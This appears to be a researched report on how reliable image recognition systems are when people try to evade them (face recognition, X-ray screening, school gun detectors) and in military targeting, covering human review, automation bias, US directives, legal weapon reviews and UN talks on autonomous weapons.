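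Dazzle make-up, which the artist Adam Harvey introduced in 2010, was designed to prevent face detection, the first step in recognition. It uses patches of contrasting colour and asymmetric hair to break up the pattern of light and dark areas that face detectors of the time relied on. It had some success against them but has become less effective as detectors have improved. It also makes the wearer easy for people to spot and follow in a crowd.

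There is better evidence on masks, which the US standards institute NIST tested in 2020. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka drew masks digitally on photographs and ran 89 face recognition algorithms on them. The best algorithms failed to match about 0.3 per cent of unmasked people with their other photographs, compared with about 5 per cent of masked people. Many other algorithms failed to match 20 to 50 per cent of masked people. Later algorithms did better as developers adapted to the pandemic. A surgical mask is therefore a poor way to avoid recognition by a good system with a clear picture, though it may help more against a distant street camera.

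Computed patterns can also fool face recognition. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif and colleagues printed spectacle frames that let wearers evade a face recogniser or pass for someone else. But they computed the frames using knowledge of the model, and a passer-by does not have that knowledge of a police system.

The Italian company Cap_able markets knitwear as protection from facial recognition and has demonstrated it on a YOLO detector, which labels the wearer as an animal. This demonstration tests person detection, so it does not show whether the knitwear prevents facial recognition. Because a jumper leaves the wearer's face uncovered, a camera that looks only for faces could still find and match it.

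Harvey's later HyperFace, a fabric covered in face-like shapes, uses decoys instead. It is meant to make a face detector pick out the false faces rather than the real one, but a system that can process many faces in one frame may process the real one as well. The false faces could still be a nuisance. Dela Cruz and colleagues note that some attacks are meant to flood a system with detections of things that aren't there or to distract its operators, and a guard who already gets 100 false alarms for each real one is easy to distract.

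### X-ray screening

Objects in an X-ray image of a suitcase overlap and show through one another, so a detector has to pick out a knife from the laptop and cables around it. Dangerous objects are rare here too. The research dataset *SIXray* (2019) has more than a million X-ray images, of which 8,929, or under 1 per cent, contain a prohibited item. This is still a far higher share than an airport would expect.

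*X-Adv* (2023) reports experiments in which physical objects made research models for X-ray detection miss prohibited items. A smuggler would not normally know the airport's model or see its output, and would also have to get past a human screener who can open the bag.

Human screeners also have trouble with rare objects. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in pictures resembling X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did, because they had got used to answering "no". A detector that marks suspicious areas could help, as long as it doesn't mark so many that screeners learn to ignore it.

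### What the rules require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It sets no minimum score, but providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to make a model make mistakes, which the article calls adversarial examples or model evasion.

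The duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The listed uses include identifying people at a distance by their faces and detecting people in border control. They do not obviously include a school camera that detects only guns, so Article 15 might not cover a system like the one at Kenwood even after 2027.

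The 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is voluntary in the United States. For models such as detectors, it distinguishes between evasion of a finished model, poisoning, and attacks that extract private information. A school could use it as a checklist when asking what a supplier has tested, but it sets no passing standard and does not cover false alarms caused by harmless objects such as snacks.

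### Whether human review is enough

Suppliers answer the base-rate problem with human review, and the calculation supports this. If reviewers dismiss 98 per cent of the thousand false alarms and wrongly dismiss 5 per cent of the real alarms, 20 false alarms and 9 real ones reach the police. Almost one in three is then real, instead of one in 106. At 30 seconds per alarm, the reviews take only about eight and a half hours for a million passages.

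The 98 per cent figure is doubtful because reviewers see only pictures the software has already flagged as showing a gun, so they will tend to make the same mistakes as the software. At Kenwood, if the complaint is right, the first reviewers approved the picture. The second group recognised the crisps within two minutes, but the police came anyway. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that the case is "exactly why human review matters", and the second group's finding supports that. But review doesn't protect anyone if a person who hasn't seen the result can still send the police. The EU's rule for face recognition is stricter on paper. Article 14 of the AI Act requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

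Guards without such software also fail. Education Week (2026) reports that a student in Dallas walked through metal detectors in April 2024 and later shot a classmate, which school police blamed on human error. In 2017 tests of US airport screeners, undercover officers got mock weapons and explosives through more than 70 per cent of the time, according to IFSEC Global. Defense Daily gives a failure rate of 96 per cent for covert tests with body scanners at eight US airports in 2015.

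These figures do not show that software would do better. The screeners at the eight airports used scanners, so the failures involved both people and machines. The testers hid their weapons, so a camera that detects only brandished guns would have found none of them. The public also cannot tell whether screening has improved since, because the government withholds the results, as the US auditor GAO (2019) did in its report on covert testing. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2020) found that the airport security agency was not monitoring how often its body scanners detected threats once in use.

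A school district deciding whether to buy a gun detector needs to compare its guards with and without the software, against the same staged attempts. If it buys one, it should keep testing the reviewers by mixing staged alerts in with the real ones, some showing replica guns and others snacks and phones. Some of the staged alerts should end in a cancellation, to check that everyone who received the alert notices the cancellation.

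## Recognition systems in military targeting

The harm caused by a recognition system's wrong label depends on who sees the label before anyone fires, and on what other information they have. When a school's gun detector mistakes a bag of crisps for a gun, the people it alerts can still see the mistake for themselves. In military targeting, the label may be one of many clues an analyst considers, or it may be the last check before a weapon hits.

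### Who decides at each step

CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) describes a drill at African Lion 2026, a US-led exercise in Morocco with 30 partner nations. Staff at an operations centre in Agadir used Maven to help choose a target hundreds of miles away. A person approved the target and ordered an artillery unit to strike. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero said the decision took three minutes and might have taken two or three hours five years earlier.

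The time saved is weak evidence of how well Maven recognises objects, because image recognition is only one of its parts. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists others, including tools that combine intelligence reports, compare courses of action and estimate collateral damage. CBS News' sources say officers query the data in plain English through Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

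The US-made Hornet drones that Ukraine uses against Russian trucks leave more to software. RFE/RL reports that their "choose-and-forget" attack could let one operator oversee several drones at once. Some experts think the Hornet can also find and strike targets on its own, but Brave1 says a person authorises every strike. That authorisation comes before impact, and a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to reach a target a kilometre away. If the chosen truck passes a bus in that time, the software has to keep tracking the truck without help. The published accounts don't report how often it fails to do so.

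In October 2026, DARPA sent four robot vehicles across a range at Fort Knox, Kentucky, to search for simulated enemy forces. One scouted ahead while three waited. After the robots found a target, one fired a simulated rocket at it from about 300 yards (270 metres). In Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, DARPA adviser Jason Gregory says the robots moved and detected targets entirely autonomously but "don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger". The article gives no count of misses or false alarms. The operator also started with a tip and satellite pictures, so the robots searched a place where they were likely to find something.

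| System | Who or what finds the object | Who selects or approves it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven at African Lion | Staff and software | A person approves the target | An artillery unit fires |
| Hornet drone | The operator or the software | The operator selects it | The drone flies into it by itself |
| Fort Knox robots | The robots | The operator approves the attack | A robot fires |

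These arrangements may not last. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command is still a plan. However, The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Army has ordered faster work on autonomous fires and target acquisition, for fielding by fiscal year 2028.

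### The argument for restraint

The case for limiting these systems rests on four premises:

1. Recognisers make more mistakes outside the conditions they were trained for.
2. War brings such conditions, and opponents deliberately create more of them.
3. The mistakes are hard to foresee, and a model may make them with high confidence.
4. Other safeguards do not reliably catch them.

Armed forces should therefore not decide to attack on the basis of a recogniser's label alone where a mistake could kill civilians. This restriction is weaker than a ban on autonomous weapons. Analysts could still use a recogniser to find places to look, and a weapon might be allowed to attack by itself where there are no civilians.

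### Unfamiliar conditions and quick retraining

The first premise still holds, although the size of the drop in accuracy on unfamiliar images has to be measured for each system. The best objection is that recognisers are getting better at such images. The gap between scores on ordinary and deliberately awkward photographs has shrunk a great deal since 2019. But that progress comes from large models trained on huge collections of everyday pictures. A cheap drone has to run a small model, and there are far fewer pictures of Russian launchers than of everyday objects. The premise matters less for targets such as a warship on the open sea, which has little around it to cause recognition errors.

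War produces new training images. A drone force that flies over the same roads every day soon has footage of them in mud, snow and smoke, so within months developers can train a recognition system on conditions that were unfamiliar at first. If they can retrain it within days, they may also keep up with opponents who change their appearance.

This is a strong reply when mistakes only waste drones, but if they can kill civilians, the developers also have to test each retrained model before using it. In the earlier example, where the paint changes every ten weeks and retraining takes four, testing each new model for ten days raises the share of time the model is out of date from 40 to 54 per cent.

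The test has to cover civilian vehicles as well as military ones. Geert De Cubber, a Belgian robotics specialist, told RFE/RL that a model trained on military buses should not generalise to school buses. That requirement conflicts with the need to recognise repainted trucks, because the more variation in colour and pattern a model learns to ignore, the fewer clues it has for telling an army lorry from a farmer's. Both kinds of lorry use the roads that Ukrainian drones patrol. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a new version mislabels fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000, testers would need it to classify about 3,000 independent examples without error, all drawn from the roads where the drones will fly.

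### Predicting the mistakes

A commander may not need to foresee every mistake if the weapon is confined to conditions where it has been tested, such as one stretch of road in daylight for the next two hours. This is the best objection to the third premise. Such limits work well against snow, night and new terrain, but less well against an opponent, who can repaint a truck or build a decoy inside the permitted area. DARPA's SABER exercises are meant to measure how much damage such an opponent can do, but no results appear to be public.

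Not every recognition system gives its wrong answers high confidence scores. The Air Force's experimental missile recogniser was badly overconfident, but the scores of several YOLO detectors stayed close to their actual precision in rain, snow and darkness. An armed force could reasonably set a threshold on such a detector's scores in those conditions, though it could not assume that the scores would remain accurate under deliberate attack.

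The third premise is therefore true of some recognisers in some conditions. Outsiders can rarely tell which recognisers and conditions these are, so anyone who wants to rely on the scores should have to justify doing so.

### Several sensors, one wrong answer

Adding a thermal camera or radar helps most in determining whether a vehicle is there at all. A lorry under a net may still be warm, and a painted outline of a lorry is flat and gives off no engine heat.

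Adding sensors helps more with identifying a vehicle as a lorry than with establishing whose lorry it is. A civilian lorry and a military one may have the same engine, weight and speed, so a camera, a thermal imager and a radar can all indicate a lorry without adding much evidence that it belongs to an army. Radio signals or a record of where the lorry has been would be better evidence, but an opponent can fake some of that too. Maurin describes making a false radio call at Pokrovsk in January 2025, pretending to speak from a trench. Two Russian soldiers left their bunker to check, and a Ukrainian drone spotted them. The call deceived people rather than a classifier, but software that combines radio signals with images could receive the same false call.

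### What the approving operator sees

Human approval, the safeguard that governments mention most, catches false alarms much better than missed targets. If a program shows the operator a cropped picture of each detection, the operator can reject a school bus that the program labelled a military truck. But the operator gets no picture of a truck that the program missed, and so can't correct that mistake.

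Take a road with 50 military trucks and 1,000 civilian vehicles. The detector reports 80 per cent of the trucks and 2 per cent of the civilian vehicles, which makes 40 correct detections and 20 false alarms. A careful operator approves 95 per cent of the correct ones and rejects 90 per cent of the false ones:

| | Trucks | Civilian vehicles | Share that are trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the road | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
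| Reported by the detector | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Approved by the operator | 38 | 2 | 95% |

Approval removes 18 of the 20 false alarms, but it can only lower the number of trucks found:

final recall = detector's recall × share of correct detections approved = 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76

If snow cuts the detector's recall to 20 per cent, the operator sees ten trucks instead of 40. On the screen, this looks the same as a quiet day. To notice the difference, someone has to watch the full video or check a random sample of frames in which the detector reported nothing.

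Cropping can also remove the evidence needed to reject a false alarm. A lorry that fills the picture looks much the same in a convoy or in a queue outside a bakery. An operator who sees the surroundings and the previous minute of video is more likely to notice the queue, but takes longer over each decision.

### Trust and time pressure

Real operators may be less careful than the one in the example. People tend to rely on automated advice even when they have better evidence in front of them, which is called automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 1999 with students in a simple flight simulation. Some students had an automated aid that usually alerted them to events needing a response. When the aid failed to flag an event that the instruments showed, these students missed it 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without the aid. When the aid gave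 wrong advice that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

The simulator study tested students rather than trained operators, and no lives depended on their answers. In a 2024 study, Horowitz and Kahn gave an identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries and found that automation bias varied with knowledge of AI. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to it, and the bias levelled off among those with the most knowledge. Training may therefore help, although the participants were members of the public.

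In the best-known military case of operators trusting a wrong classification, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. A British inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile and that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A Pentagon advisory board later noted that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. Patriot used radar rather than images, but the crew had to judge its classification much as an operator judges a label from a computer vision system.

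If haste or trust in the detector led the operator in the road example to reject only half of the false alarms instead of 90 per cent, the number of civilian vehicles approved for attack would rise from two to ten. The detector would be unchanged, and the record would still show a human decision before every strike.

Decoys could add to the pressure. Maurin hypothesizes that even a decoy the other side eventually rejects may first take up an analyst's attention.

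A fast operation can still include careful human review. RUSI mentions claims that the US military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds. If 50 people had been reviewing targets throughout, each target could have received 72 minutes of one person's time, and staff may have prepared many targets months before. The three minutes at African Lion are also hard to interpret without knowing how long the approving officer spent looking at the picture. RUSI's broader concern that people may end up having to keep pace with the machine is reasonable, but testing it would require records of how long reviewers looked at targets and how often they rejected them.

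### Human error under fire

The strongest objection to the argument accepts all four premises but holds that the people who would decide instead also make fatal mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. In August 2021 the US military followed a white car around Kabul for hours, with several people watching on video, then mistook it for a bomber's car and destroyed it, killing ten civilians, including seven children.

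If a recogniser made fewer such mistakes than people do, insisting on human judgement would lead to more deaths. But two notorious cases are too few to establish a human error rate, and in the few public figures that compare analysts with Maven, the analysts did considerably better. A fair test would give people, software, and people working with the software the same scenes, with civilians in them, and the same time limits.

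Average error rates are not enough to compare recognition software with human gunners, because software repeats its errors. Two tired gunners are unlikely to misjudge the same bus, but 1,000 drones running the same model may all mislabel every bus of that type until somebody notices. However, one update can correct all 1,000 drones, while no training course can correct every gunner at once.

Robots also reduce the risk to soldiers. A soldier who waits to identify a figure in a doorway may be shot, but a robot can wait because its owner would lose only a machine. First Lieutenant Vincent Gasparri, who leads an Army innovation team, told CBS News that two robots replaced about 40 people in one exercise at African Lion. The lower risk is a good reason to send a robot first, but the robot does not have to decide when to fire. At African Lion, a person remotely controlled the machine gun on Overland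 AI's robot vehicle.

#### The Minab school

In the most serious recent case, a US strike in 2026 hit an elementary school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab. NDTV gives an estimate of 120 children killed, and RUSI puts the number of civilians killed at nearly 200. RUSI's analysts write that the strike appears to have resulted from faulty historical data, which they class as a human error. They think AI tools were almost certainly involved in some of the tracking, modelling or choice of weapon. The case offers little evidence either way about image recognition.

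That is an outside assessment, and it does not establish that a vision model examined the school, let alone mislabelled it. If the assessment is right, the case belongs under the fourth premise. Checking a target against stored records is one safeguard meant to catch a recogniser's mistakes, and it fails when the records are out of date.

### Unequal costs

A missed truck usually costs an opportunity, and another drone may find it an hour later. Nobody can undo a strike on a bus. Let p be the probability that an object is a military target, G the value of hitting a real target and H the harm of hitting a civilian object. Attacking does more good than harm on average only if

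p × G > (1 − p) × H, which means p > H / (G + H)

If the harm of hitting a civilian object is 99 times the gain from hitting a military one, the expected gain from a strike exceeds the expected harm only when the probability that the target is military is above 99 per cent. A model that outputs a probability above 99 per cent but is right only 80 per cent of the time would pass this test, and one strike in five would hit a civilian object.

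The formula is useful for setting thresholds, but it is not a legal standard. Additional Protocol I of 1977, the main treaty on the conduct of hostilities, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If in doubt, they must presume that a school or a house is not in military use. The treaty does not specify how certain they must be as a percentage. The United States has not ratified it.

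Missing a real target is sometimes worse than firing at a false one. If a ship's defences miss an incoming missile, the crew may die, while firing at a piece of debris wastes an interceptor. It makes sense to give software more autonomy in such cases, at least where airliners don't fly.

Missed detections can also kill civilians. If a detector finds a truck but not the four people unloading flour from it, the estimate of collateral damage will be too low. The same program may therefore need a high threshold for "military truck" and a low one for "person", since a false report of a bystander only delays an attack.

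### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023, sets out US policy on who must decide to attack. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the original version defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack its own targets. The 2023 definition is nearly identical. The directive does not ban such weapons, but their design must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each shot. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, adds that the people who authorise or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

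Several requirements in US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous weapons, address brittleness. Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

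The senior review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, or to supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack. If US forces used the Hornet as Brave1 describes it, it would probably count as semi-autonomous, and so would the Fort Knox robots. Maven suggests targets but is not a weapon, so it appears to fall outside the directive. If so, none of the three would need the senior review, although all three depend on a person to judge what software has picked out.

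The public cannot check how strict the reviews are. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the 2023 directive to account for AI's growing capabilities, according to WTOP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September. No new version appears to have been published by late November, so the 2023 text is the latest available.

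Allies use different wording. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes Britain's commitment to "context-appropriate human involvement" and NATO's to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases specifies what an operator must be able to see, or for how long.

### Legal reviews of weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States conducts similar reviews under its own policy. A reviewer asks, among other things, whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a military target or whether it is indiscriminate by nature.

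A legal review of a shell remains valid as long as the shell is unchanged, but a recogniser's accuracy depends on where it is used and how it was last trained. A drone that can tell tanks from tractors in Ukraine may not be able to do so in the Philippines, and test results from last month may not apply to a model that has since been retrained. A useful review would therefore specify the conditions it covers and expire when the model changes substantially. Repeating the full review for every small update would be unworkable, so developers and lawyers would have to agree in advance on the tests an update must pass.

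Pressure to review weapons faster is growing. A memo on counter-drone weapons that Hegseth signed in September 2026 says lawyers should complete their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, it also directs the services to reuse one another's test results and bars repeat safety reviews of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Hegseth issued a corrected version in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

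Ten days may be enough if the test data are good, and delay is dangerous when drones are attacking a base. Much depends on what counts as the same use and what counts as a material change. A vision-guided system's false alarm rate might change if a commander moves it from a desert to a port full of gulls, even though the system itself is the same.

### The UN talks

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a rule. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. Members instead agreed at the conference to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks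 on AI killer robots* (2026).

The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 nations backed binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. A treaty remains possible because the group of government experts that will do the work may recommend a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretting a missed opportunity, a month after 163 states backed negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly.

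The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons would directly affect those that use brittle recognisers, but only if the experts define "unpredictable". Under one workable definition, a weapon would be unpredictable unless its user had measured its error rates, in conditions like those of the planned attack, against people trying to fool it. Few if any published tests of recognisers would meet that standard.

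Which weapons a treaty covers matters as much as the standard it sets. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. A Hornet that chose which truck to attack would fit that description, but one whose operator tapped a box the software had already drawn might not, even if the operator looked at it for only a second.
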